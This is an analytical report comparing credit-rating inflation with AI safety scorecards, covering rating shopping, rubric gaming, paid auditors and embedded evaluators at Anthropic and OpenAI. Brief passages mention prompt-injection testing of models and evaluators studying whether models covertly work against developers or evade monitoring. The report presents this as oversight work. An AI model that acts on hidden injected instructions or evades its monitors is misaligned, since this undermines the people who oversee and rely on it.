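| US states (S&P) | After 2010 | Higher, more stable ratings | Not known | Unclear |
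| Structured products, mainly commercial mortgages | After the crisis | New agencies more generous than old ones | Top grades common by design | Probably, but less than before |
| Private letter ratings held by US life insurers | 2020 to 2025 | Grades one to three notches too high | Not shown | Yes, among the better grades |

It is therefore fair to say that ratings of structured products clustered at the top up to 2007, but not that any ratings have done so since. Inflated ratings persisted for longer, but only in markets where somebody could choose the rater and gain from the result. The record of corporate ratings suggests the opposite risk, that a rater afraid for its reputation may become too severe.

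### What differs for AI developers

The clustering of credit ratings at the top in 2007 depended on tranching, in which issuers pooled debts and sold the safest share with a top rating. Safety grades have no equivalent, since AI developers can't be pooled and divided this way. AI scorecards differ from credit ratings in four other ways, not all of them reassuring.

A two-notch difference in the rating of a $100 million bond can change the capital an insurer must hold by almost $3 million. A D+ for safety may embarrass Meta, but no law ties the capital a developer must hold to its safety grade. California's SB 53 and the EU code also set no minimum score from SaferAI or anyone else.

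Current AI safety raters, such as the non-profit Future of Life Institute, don't depend on fees from the companies they grade. The closest parallel to the credit raters' conflict of interest is that SaferAI helped G42 with its framework. Developers also can't take their business elsewhere the way the banks did in 2014.

These two differences remove the strongest known causes of inflation. The others would make inflation harder to notice if it came from somewhere else.

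Drexler and Polacek had tens of thousands of bonds, and their one-notch estimate for the full sample was still only marginally significant. The AI Safety Index covers nine developers. If its reviewers became a notch too generous to all of them, no statistical test on so few companies could distinguish that from a real improvement in safety.

The other is that AI safety has no frequent, comparable failure like default. Moody's had to cut its CDO ratings within months because the losses were visible, and private ratings look too high because some of the bonds have already defaulted. Investors demanded higher yields on privately rated bonds even before those defaults, and a regulator can now use that difference to challenge a rating. A safety grade such as a C+ can't be checked this way because no market yield reflects a developer's safety.

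## What would push AI safety grades upwards without safer practice?

As of late 2026, better paperwork is the most likely reason grades would rise without safer practice. Companies can see what raters look for and write it into their safety frameworks, and new laws require the largest developers to write much of it anyway. Developers could shop for lenient raters only if they chose and paid them, and the first legal requirement for such audits doesn't begin until January 2028. Other pressures hold grades down, and grades that are too low mislead readers just as much.

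### How honest raters produce inflated grades

*Ratings shopping and asset complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) presents a model in which rating shopping inflates published grades even though every rater is honest.

Suppose a company that deserves a C asks three raters to grade it and publishes only the best grade. Each rater is equally likely to give it a C-, a C or a C+, regardless of what the other two give, so the raters' grades are right on average. The chance that no rater gives it a C+ is (2/3)³, or 30%. The company therefore publishes a C+ 70% of the time, a C 26% of the time and a C- 4% of the time. On average, the published grade is two-thirds of a step too high.

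The effect shrinks when raters agree more. If each rater gives the right grade 90% of the time and is a step too high or too low 5% of the time each, the company has a C+ to publish only 14% of the time. Issuers had paid for credit ratings since the 1970s, but the upward bias was recent. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that it appeared once assets had become so complex that honest forecasts differed enough to make shopping for ratings worthwhile.

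Shopping distorts the ranking most when only some companies do it. Suppose a second company deserves a C-. If both companies ask one rater, the better one gets the higher grade 67% of the time. If only the weaker one shops among three raters, that falls to 44%. If both shop, the grades are too high, but the better company gets the higher one 78% of the time, because the best of three grades varies less than a single grade.

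Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, added raters who may lie and investors who take ratings at face value. In their model, a rater posts a fee, examines an investment and shows the issuer its report. The issuer pays only if it wants the report published, so a bad rating can cost the rater its fee. But the rater's reputation suffers if an investment it rated highly defaults. Suppose the fee is $1 million and such a default would cost the rater $5 million in later business. If a weak investment has a 10% chance of defaulting, the expected loss is $0.5 million, which is less than the fee, so the rater profits by inflating the grade. If the chance is 30%, the expected loss is $1.5 million, and the rater does better by grading honestly.

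Bolton and his co-authors also found that investors can be worse off with two raters than with one. If an honest rater is right 80% of the time, a bad investment gets a good report 20% of the time. With two such raters, it gets at least one good report 36% of the time. Investors who know that the issuer asked both raters can allow for the missing report, but trusting investors can't.

Some of these conditions hold for AI. Raters disagree about the same company, many readers see only a letter, and a rater who is too generous runs little risk of exposure, because AI has no equivalent of default. But developers can't suppress a grade they dislike, because the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI publish whatever they find. OpenAI could quote its high score for keeping White House pledges and leave out its much lower one from SaferAI, but anyone can look up the SaferAI score.

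Companies have more choice over which outside experts test their models before release. The Future of Life Institute changed its latest survey to ask about each tester's financial and governance ties to the company, and whether the tester depends on the company for business. Reviewers can then see how independent the testing was, as well as how much was done.

### Writing to the rubric

SaferAI publishes its 65 criteria and their weights, along with suggestions for how every company could raise each score. A company could adopt the suggested wording without changing what its engineers do. Replacing "we may consider" with "we will" could be enough to gain points.

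Google DeepMind scored 12% for governance. If it copied the best governance provisions from other companies and changed nothing else, that score would rise to 75% and its overall score would rise from 20% to 36%, ahead of Anthropic's 34%. Some of those provisions would be hard to fake, since outsiders can often find out whether a company has an executive risk officer. They would find it much harder to check a promise that the officer can overrule a product launch.

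A company can most easily raise its grade without safer practice when the rater scores only documents, publishes its criteria and can't check what happens inside the company. SaferAI's ratings meet all three conditions. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for the sake of their reputation. They also intend to keep their method fixed, which will let readers follow a company over time but also let companies write documents to fit criteria they expect to stay the same.

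It is harder for a company to raise its AI Safety Index grade just by writing better documents, because reviewers choose their own weights and frameworks count for only a sixth of the score. An A instead of a C for Google DeepMind's framework would add about a third of a point to its overall score. The institute also tells reviewers to grade risk assessments that companies have carried out, not ones they have only promised.

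The index's Safety Frameworks grades have risen steadily. Companies may have been writing their frameworks mainly for regulators, rather than to score well on the rubric. The institute reports that five companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, and that these have "weak teeth". Some still lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. SaferAI's criteria include all of these, so a company set on a high score would have added them.

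There is also a good case for companies copying each other's safety promises. Stelling and colleagues want them to do this because one company's promise is evidence that others could make it too. A written promise gives staff and journalists something to hold the company to, and in California a company can be fined for breaking it.

The threat of a fine can also push scores down. Stelling and colleagues concede that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, so a cautious lawyer might change "will" back to "may". The score would fall even if the company kept testing its models as before.

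### The G42 case

SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, then ranked it third of twelve, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI discloses this role in two footnotes to the ratings paper. Credit raters have a similar conflict of interest when they sell advice before a rating, a service that Bolton and colleagues mention.

Even if the scoring was fair and involved no favouritism, G42 could have gained an advantage, since advisers who know a rubric are likely to produce a document that does well on it. G42's scores are compatible with that. It got 38% for governance, second only to Anthropic, but averaged about 20% on the other three headings, where Meta and Google DeepMind each averaged about 23%. Governance has the highest peer ceiling, so companies can gain most there by borrowing existing provisions.

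SaferAI can reasonably point out that it disclosed the connection, that it published the quotation and reasoning behind every score, and that 24% is a low score. If the criteria describe good risk management, helping a company meet them is useful, and G42's framework may simply be better than Meta's.

That answers the charge of favouritism fairly well, but G42's third place isn't secure. It leads Meta by three points, and a gap of less than about four doesn't mean much. A little unconscious generosity in the scoring could account for the lead. Someone outside SaferAI could test this by rescoring G42 on the 65 criteria, though the result wouldn't show whether G42 does what its framework promises.

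### Laws that require the same documents

Several sets of rules now require much the same paperwork from large developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says that Illinois's SB 315 largely follows California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. All three require a published framework, transparency reports and reports of critical safety incidents. DLA Piper (2026) sees an emerging national standard in these state laws. Raters grade most of the subjects that an Illinois framework must cover, which LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists as catastrophic risks, safeguards, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the risks of models that a company uses in-house.

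A legal minimum raises the grades of companies below it and does little for those above. Suppose the laws brought every company in the July index up to at least a C- for Safety Frameworks, the grade Meta already has. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would keep their grades, and the other six would all have a C-.

| Safety Frameworks domain | July 2026 | With a minimum of C- |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the nine grades | 1.23 | 1.91 |
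| Standard deviation | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Pairs with different letters | 34 of 36 | 21 of 36 |

The overall scores would move much less. Mistral would gain at most 0.28 points and still fail. xAI would gain about 0.1, just enough to turn its F into a D-.

Whether laws raise grades without safer practice depends on which companies they cover. The four companies with no framework are Chinese or French, and Illinois's audit rule, for example, applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The EU's Code of Practice has a wider geographic reach, but if a company sends its framework to the EU AI Office and publishes nothing, the index's reviewers have nothing new to grade.

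The Illinois law could also affect Governance and Accountability, which mostly covers whistleblowing. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers must run an anonymous reporting process, give monthly updates to staff who report concerns, and send quarterly summaries to directors. A company could comply and earn better marks for its whistleblowing policy even if nobody there dared to report a concern. The index has a separate indicator for whistleblowing culture, but reviewers often have little evidence on it.

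When a law raises a developer's safety grade, the developer's practice may not have become safer. For example, three developers might each respond to the law by publishing a new section on testing for biological weapons risk, and each move from a D to a C. The first had never run such tests and starts because of the law, so it deserves the better grade. The second had always run them without saying so. Its practice hasn't changed, but its old grade was too low and the new one is more accurate. The third copies the section from a competitor and runs no tests, so its new grade is inflated. The published documents could look the same in all three cases.

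Someone therefore has to check what the companies do. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audits as part of a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended. Good auditors should catch the developer that copied, but that developer will be paying them.

### Auditors whom developers pay

A large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. California and New York have no such requirement. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor must be competent in frontier model safety, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result.

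The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 also provides for outside checks. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls voluntary. In one of the four commitments quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company agrees to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", which reports to a committee of the company's board. The commitments don't specify who pays the auditor or require anyone to publish the findings.

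| | Who chooses the rater? | Who pays? | What does the public see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings in Bolton and colleagues' model | Issuer, after seeing the rating | Issuer, only if it publishes the rating | Only the ratings the issuer buys |
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | Not the developers | Grades, evidence and some comments |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | Developer | Developer, whatever the result | Summary and redacted report |
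| White House accord | Company; the government appoints no auditor | Not specified | No publication required |

Bolton and colleagues recommend three remedies for inflated credit ratings, and the Illinois law contains a version of each. The first is to make issuers pay before seeing the rating, and Illinois bars fees that depend on the result. The second is to publish every rating, and Illinois developers must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the redacted copy also goes to the state's emergency management agency. The third is oversight of the raters' methods, and Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices.

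Even under these rules, a developer can ask several firms how they would approach the audit and hire the most accommodating one, before there is any report to publish. Bolton and colleagues acknowledge that compulsory disclosure can't stop this kind of implicit shopping. An auditor whose fee doesn't depend on this year's result can also still worry about losing next year's contract. That worry grows with the size of the client, and very few AI developers will need these audits. Credit raters had the same problem with large clients. In a sample of subprime mortgage deals before the crisis, 12 banks and other arrangers brought in 80% of the business.

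Law firms describe the audit's scope somewhat differently. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* refers to model risks and mitigations, but DLA Piper quotes the law as requiring an audit "of compliance" with its section on frameworks. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied and explain any deviations. Most developers could honestly pass, which is another reason to expect good results. If they all pass, the headline result won't separate them, though the listed deviations might. A developer that promises little in its framework may also find it easier to comply.

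Clean audits could then raise grades elsewhere. SaferAI gives companies credit for committing to outside audits, and on some criteria a company can earn full marks for strong outside evaluation even if it does little evaluation itself. The index also has an indicator for independent review of safety evaluations. Mark Zuckerberg has already written that the accord's controls and audits should give people more confidence that each company's technology will work as intended.

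The accord has fewer protections against this than the Illinois law. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it sets no single testing method, and the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards themselves. That might produce useful common tests, since the companies know their systems best, but it also lets them help write the standards for their own audits.

In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 covers organisations that will assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. According to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, a state agency will set the requirements for selecting and regulating the assessors. CIO Dive reports that the register will have standards for independence, transparency and integrity. If developers pay the assessors, those rules could matter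 as much as the ban on result-based fees does in Illinois. None of these schemes has yet produced a grade that a scorecard could inflate.

### Raters with reasons to be harsh

A rater funded by donations loses no fee when it fails a company, so it doesn't face the pressure to inflate grades in Bolton and colleagues' model. But it may face pressure to grade harshly. Donors motivated by fear of advanced AI may prefer to fund a rater that finds danger, and a rater that gave every company an A would have trouble justifying another grant.

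The Future of Life Institute has a political interest too, since good grades would weaken its case for banning the development of superintelligence for now. The institute chooses the reviewers, the indicators and the evidence, though it doesn't give the grades itself.

The average Current Harms grade of the six companies in every edition rose slightly in July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute added indicators on serious incidents and military work. Companies mostly have something to lose on these indicators, so they may have held back a larger rise, but the figures show no sign of a new downward bias. The Institute believes that the domain understates real harm, and it plans to cover more effects that are difficult to measure. Those it describes as missing or hard to quantify include self-harm linked to chatbots, damage to education and concentration of power. If it adds them, companies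 could get lower grades for conduct that hasn't changed.

The institute also has reasons not to grade too harshly. It wants companies to answer its survey, and Max Tegmark cites their answers as evidence that the index has influence. Rising grades would support that claim, so low grades that slowly improve would suit the institute best. The index has shown roughly that pattern since 2024, but accurate grades would show it too if a young industry were improving its safety practice.

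Credit raters became harsher on companies after 2010, when new penalties made them fear being too generous. AI raters face no such penalties. They could still suffer if they gave a company a B shortly before a disaster, whereas few people would remember an undeserved D.

### When models become more dangerous

Grades can also fall because the risks that safeguards must address have grown. Suppose a company's safeguards stop 99% of attempts to misuse its model. Two years later they stop 99.5%, but a successful attempt can do ten times as much damage. Half as many attempts succeed, but the expected damage is five times as high. The company's grade would rise if reviewers graded effort but fall if they graded adequacy.

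The AI Safety Index is mainly meant to measure whether safety practices are adequate, so a lower grade would be correct and would mislead only readers who thought the company had become less careful. Capabilities have risen fast enough for this to matter. The institute's July report calls the first half of 2026 a turning point and notes that the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release.

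Grade deflation would be real if reviewers raised their standards faster than the danger grew. A legal minimum could encourage this, because reviewers may stop giving credit for having a framework once every large developer has to publish one. A company that wrote its framework voluntarily in 2024 could then get a lower grade even though it is no less safe than it was that year.

At present, a harsher panel would make the index's letter grades worse at telling companies apart than a more lenient one would, because so many companies score near the bottom. If every July score were 0.3 points lower, about one step on the letter scale, five companies would fail instead of three, and the number of pairs with different letters would fall from 31 of 36 to 25. If every score were 0.3 points higher, only Mistral would fail, and 33 pairs would have different letters, though some of the extra distinctions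 would be too small to trust. The scores would keep the same order in both cases. But after the 0.3-point drop, the letters would no longer separate Z.ai from Mistral, whose scores are far enough apart to distinguish if reviewers' errors are independent.

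## What kind of scale would tell developers apart better?

A better scale would show how uncertain each score is and how much of the evidence reviewers could check independently. Adding more grades would do little, because reviewers would still rely mostly on documents that the companies chose to publish.

So far, AI developers' safety grades have not crowded at the top of the scale. Restaurant grades, energy labels and crash-test ratings have, and each case shows the drawbacks of trying to fix the problem.

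### Restaurants, fridges and crash tests

New York City restaurants post their hygiene grade in the window. Inspectors add up points for violations, and a restaurant with 13 points or fewer gets an A, one with 14 to 27 a B and one with 28 or more a C. Many restaurants score 12 or 13, but far fewer score 14. A restaurant can't easily aim for exactly 13 points, so inspectors are probably giving borderline kitchens the benefit of the doubt.

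Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, studied more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten US jurisdictions for *Fudging the Nudge* (2012). San Diego's grades had a ceiling effect, with nearly every restaurant getting an A. New York's grades varied more, but they were of little use to diners because a good score did not meaningfully predict a clean kitchen later on.

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), by Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, is much more favourable. Los Angeles County introduced grade cards in 1998, and Jin and Leslie found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to hygiene and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. If that is right, crude letter grades can make kitchens cleaner even if they rank kitchens badly. But Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure Through Restaurant Hygiene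 Grading*, found that better data didn't support the link between the cards and the fall in illness. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before the county introduced the cards, and illness fell just as much in other southern counties that hadn't changed their grading.

The AI Safety Index shows no sign of the generosity that New York shows to scores near a grade boundary. Of the five July scores within 0.05 points of a boundary, three (Anthropic's, OpenAI's and xAI's) fell just short of the better letter. Reviewers would also struggle to know which companies were just short, because the institute averages the grades after reviewers give them.

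The EU's energy label began in the 1990s with classes from A to G. According to the European Commission, two-thirds of the fridges and washing machines sold in 2006 were in class A. The EU added A+, A++ and A+++ above A, and by 2017 more than 90% of those sold were in the three new classes. Heinzle and Wüstenhagen (2012) found in an experiment that shoppers gave energy efficiency less weight when the label had the extra classes than when it ran from A to G.

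In March 2021 the EU returned to an A-to-G scale for several kinds of appliance and set the boundaries so that almost nothing on sale would get an A. An A+++ appliance could become a B or a C without using any more electricity. Under EU law, the Commission must consider rescaling a label again once 30% of units sold are in class A, or 50% are in A and B, if it expects the technology to keep improving.

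No company has ever had an A in any domain of the AI Safety Index, so a rule like this wouldn't affect the index for now. The same rule applied to Fs instead of As would already affect it, since six of the nine companies have an F in Existential Safety.

Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars and gives them up to five stars, raises its requirements every few years. The Fiat Punto earned five stars in 2005 and none in 2017, when Euro NCAP tested much the same design against newer requirements and gave it 0% for driver assistance. The Renault Zoe also fell from five stars to none, between 2013 and 2021, but Renault had fitted a less protective side airbag in that time. Someone who saw only the stars couldn't tell that only the Zoe had got worse.

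AI raters have the same difficulty, because they need a standard that tightens as models become more dangerous and a way to tell whether companies are improving. The index could publish two scores, one for all its indicators and one for a fixed core graded against unchanged standards. Most of the core already exists, since 31 of the 37 indicators date from July 2025 or earlier. The six newer ones are all in Current Harms and Information Sharing. Reviewers give one letter for a whole domain, so in those two they would have to give a second letter that ignores the newer indicators, which adds 18 grades for a reviewer who covers both. The main drawback is that companies could write documents to fit the fixed standards, as they already can with SaferAI's criteria.

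### Telling weak companies apart

Adding grades would improve the index most at the bottom of its scale, where an F covers everything below 0.7 points. The rubric by Alaga and colleagues has an E between D and F, for a framework that minimally satisfies a criterion instead of failing it completely. An E in Existential Safety might have suited Meta, which had begun to engage with these risks but got the same F as companies that hadn't. Even if the E were worth 0.35 points, it would add only 0.06 to Meta's overall score, so it would mainly help people reading about that domain.

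Raters could also remove questions that every company answers alike, which would widen the gaps between scores but leave the companies in the same order. In the White House study, all 16 companies got the same result on three questions. Without those three, OpenAI's score would rise from 83.3% to 85.2% and Apple's would fall from 13.3% to 7.4%. The gap widens because each remaining question counts for more, so any scoring mistake would count for more too. Dropping a question that every company fails would also hide an industry-wide failure from readers.

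Splitting such a question is more useful. If no company has run a human uplift trial on its latest model, raters could ask how recently each company ran one, or whether it has published a plan for the next. Those answers might differ between companies. But the questionnaire would be longer, and companies would get some credit for partial measures, which readers who want to know whether a company's safety measures are adequate may not want.

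Paired comparisons would deal more directly with the problem of companies sharing the lowest grade. A reviewer reads the evidence on two companies and says which is better, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a ranking. A strict reviewer and a lenient one can make the same choice even if they would give different letter grades, and two companies that would both get an F can still be clearly ranked.

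Nine companies form 36 pairs, so a reviewer comparing them in all six domains would make 216 choices, compared with 54 grades now. The institute could reduce this to 48 by comparing only companies next to each other in the ranking. But a small panel's choices would often be inconclusive. If seven reviewers compare OpenAI and Google DeepMind and six prefer OpenAI, a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance one time in eight. Only a unanimous choice would meet the usual 5% standard. Paired comparisons also can't show whether a company's safety practices are adequate, since one of two reckless companies would still be ranked higher, so they would have to supplement the letter grades rather than replace them.

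### Making the reviewers' error visible

The easiest improvement would be for the Future of Life Institute to publish how much its reviewers disagree. Readers could then calculate an error margin instead of assuming one.

The institute could publish every reviewer's grades without names, but there are only seven reviewers and their specialisms are public, so readers might guess whose grades were unusually low. Shuffling the columns separately in each domain would protect reviewers better, but it would also hide whether a reviewer who favours Anthropic in one domain favours it in all of them, and the margin depends heavily on that. The institute could instead calculate and publish the standard deviation between reviewers, after allowing for strictness, and the correlation between a reviewer's errors in different domains. These two figures would reveal almost nothing about any individual reviewer.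 If five reviewers grade each domain, one edition would be enough to estimate the standard deviation to within roughly 10%.

Sample cases would help correct for differences in strictness between reviewers. Each reviewer would grade a few companies that earlier panels had already graded, using the same evidence. If earlier panels gave these cases an average of 2.0 and a new reviewer gives them 1.6, the institute would add 0.4 to all of that reviewer's grades. If a reviewer grades four sample cases in each of four domains, that makes 16 grades. With the 0.7 points of disagreement assumed earlier, the correction would typically be off by 0.7 / √16, or about 0.18 points, which is well below the 0.5 points by which strictness might vary.

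Regrading old evidence would hardly change the order of companies, but it would make editions comparable. If the next panel regraded OpenAI's evidence from December 2024 and gave it a lower score than the original panel did, expectations must have risen. Anthropic's flat score since July 2025 would then look better than it does now. However, each reviewer would have to spend several unpaid hours grading companies when nobody is waiting for the results.

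Neither remedy stops a reviewer's general opinion of a company from affecting its grades in every domain. Blind second grading might, if a second group graded the same evidence without seeing the first group's grades or the companies' names. If Anthropic did worse with its name removed, the difference would be a direct estimate of how much its reputation had raised its grades. This should work for whistleblowing policies and perhaps for frameworks. It can't work for incidents, because any expert would recognise, for example, the company whose Grok model made sexualised images.

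The institute could also recruit more reviewers and give each of them less to grade. If opinions carry over completely and seven reviewers share the work, two companies must be about 0.73 points apart to be distinguishable. With 15 reviewers who each grade two domains, that gap falls to 0.50. Separating Anthropic from OpenAI at their July scores would take 27 reviewers, and separating OpenAI from Google DeepMind would take 52. A larger panel still wouldn't remove the effect of an opinion that the whole field shares.

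### The July grades as bands

The institute could also replace the letters with numbered bands, so that companies sharing a band are those that reviewers can't reliably tell apart. The next table does this for July 2026, using the margins worked out earlier of 0.35 points if errors are independent and 0.87 points if they carry over completely.

| Company | Score | Letter | Band, independent errors | Band, errors carried across domains |
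|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 2 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | 4 | 3 and 4 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | 4 | 3 and 4 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 4 and 5 | 3 and 4 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 5 | 3 and 4 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 5 | 4 |

Some companies are in two bands because they score too close to companies that can be told apart from each other. If errors are independent, for example, xAI is too close to both Z.ai and Mistral to separate from either, but Z.ai and Mistral are far enough apart to separate from each other.

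If the errors are independent, a reader learns almost nothing from the bands, because the letters already separate nearly the same companies. If the errors carry over, a reader learns much more, above all that the C+ and the two Cs at the top don't show who is ahead. The bands would also stop journalists from reporting a change of grade when a score falls as little as OpenAI's did.

But a band hides which company is more likely to be better. OpenAI and Google DeepMind share a band in both columns. Assuming any true gap between them was equally likely beforehand, their scores make it about 93% likely that OpenAI is ahead if errors are independent, and 73% if errors carry over. An engineer choosing between the two should take the better score seriously, even though it isn't proof. Bands are even less useful to a legislator, because they only compare companies and don't show whether any of them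 is good enough.

With bands, too, a small difference in score can change a company's placement. Anthropic is alone in its band in the fourth column by only 0.03 points, so another panel could easily put OpenAI in the same band.

Score ranges avoid that edge and still give a verdict. With independent errors, the 95% range extends about 0.25 points either side of the score, which would make Anthropic "C+ to B-", OpenAI "C to C+" and Google DeepMind "C- to C". If errors carry over, the range extends 0.61 points either side, and Anthropic becomes "C to B". Readers tend to misread overlapping ranges, though. The ranges for Anthropic and OpenAI overlap between 2.41 and 2.53, yet with independent errors the gap between their scores is just large enough to be statistically significant, because the two scores are unlikely to be wrong by that much in opposite directions. The best format is probably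 the score with its range, and the letter in smaller type.

### Why finer grading of public documents adds little

Suppose the five pupils from the arithmetic class could choose which homework to hand in. Marking out of 100 instead of 10 would let the teacher make finer distinctions between the work they handed in, but the teacher still wouldn't know about any homework Dev had left at home.

The same thing limits AI grades. Suppose a company's publications make its practices look better or worse than they are, with an assumed standard deviation of 0.5 points on the grade scale. With the smaller estimate of reviewer error, 0.13, the total error is √(0.13² + 0.5²), or 0.52. Perfect reviewers would reduce that only to 0.50. If inside access halved the error from publications, the total would fall to 0.28 with the same reviewers.

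For example, Anthropic published a report in August 2026 on the risks of its models, including the risk from AI that speeds up AI research. METR then read a private version along with other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thinks they may plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". A reviewer who saw only the public report could have missed this, even with a scale precise to two decimal places.

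Raters can avoid some of the problem by testing models themselves, as Euro NCAP does when it crashes cars. Whitehead reports that in Gray Swan's test of hidden malicious instructions, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even a coarse scale can show a difference that large. However, testing a released model can't show whether the company would delay a dangerous one, or how it handles models it uses only in-house.

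The Future of Life Institute notes in its July report that some people now see more need than ever for external verification, which its own index can't provide.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic has come much closer to doing so.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so evaluators should see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier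 see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact details. METR is in the top tier, with similar publication rights and much wider access.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying they can see "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* more bluntly calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet the promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September.

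| Evaluator | Where | What it examines | Limits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices; six staff with access close to that of internal risk teams | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Reuters |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Needs approval to publish | Reuters |
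| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers; six people for four months | Can't publish what staff say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently | Mowshowitz |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers only that run | Mowshowitz |
| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests, for six weeks from early December | Can't publish results on models used only in-house | Transluce |
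| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | Mowshowitz |

Critics mostly object to how little assessors at OpenAI can learn from its staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

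These complaints matter for grading because staff can reveal problems that an assessor wouldn't know to look for. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, it used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Documents alone would have limited METR to what people had thought to write down.

METR's latest work at Anthropic also shows a drawback of relying on secret evidence. Over about 11 weeks, METR studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, under an arrangement that predates the embedded programme. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the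 redactions by saying the details could help others go faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR thinks the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Readers therefore have to trust METR more if they want to rely less on Anthropic. METR takes no payment for this work, though ETV Bharat notes that AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. The companies also choose their evaluators, and Reuters reported earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outsiders could publish.

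### Grading the evidence as well as the company

The biggest problem with using these arrangements for a scorecard is that they differ between companies. METR works at both companies, but it has a broad view of Anthropic and, for now, a close view of only one training run at OpenAI. Its findings can't yet show which company is safer. They would be much more useful if METR had the same access to both companies and asked them the same question, even a narrow one such as how often a model tried to evade monitoring in the past six months.

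Uneven access can also penalize companies for being open. Suppose two companies both deserve a C+ but appear to deserve a B. One gives an evaluator access, the evaluator finds its weaknesses, and reviewers lower its grade to a C+. The other stays closed and keeps its B, so the less open company gets a higher grade even though both deserve the same one.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside audits, has proposed a way to show the difference. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, defines four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems. The highest is continuous checking that should still work if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A level describes how far someone has verified a company's claims, so a scorecard could print it beside the grade. In the invented example,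 readers would see that an auditor had checked the C+ and that nobody had checked the B.

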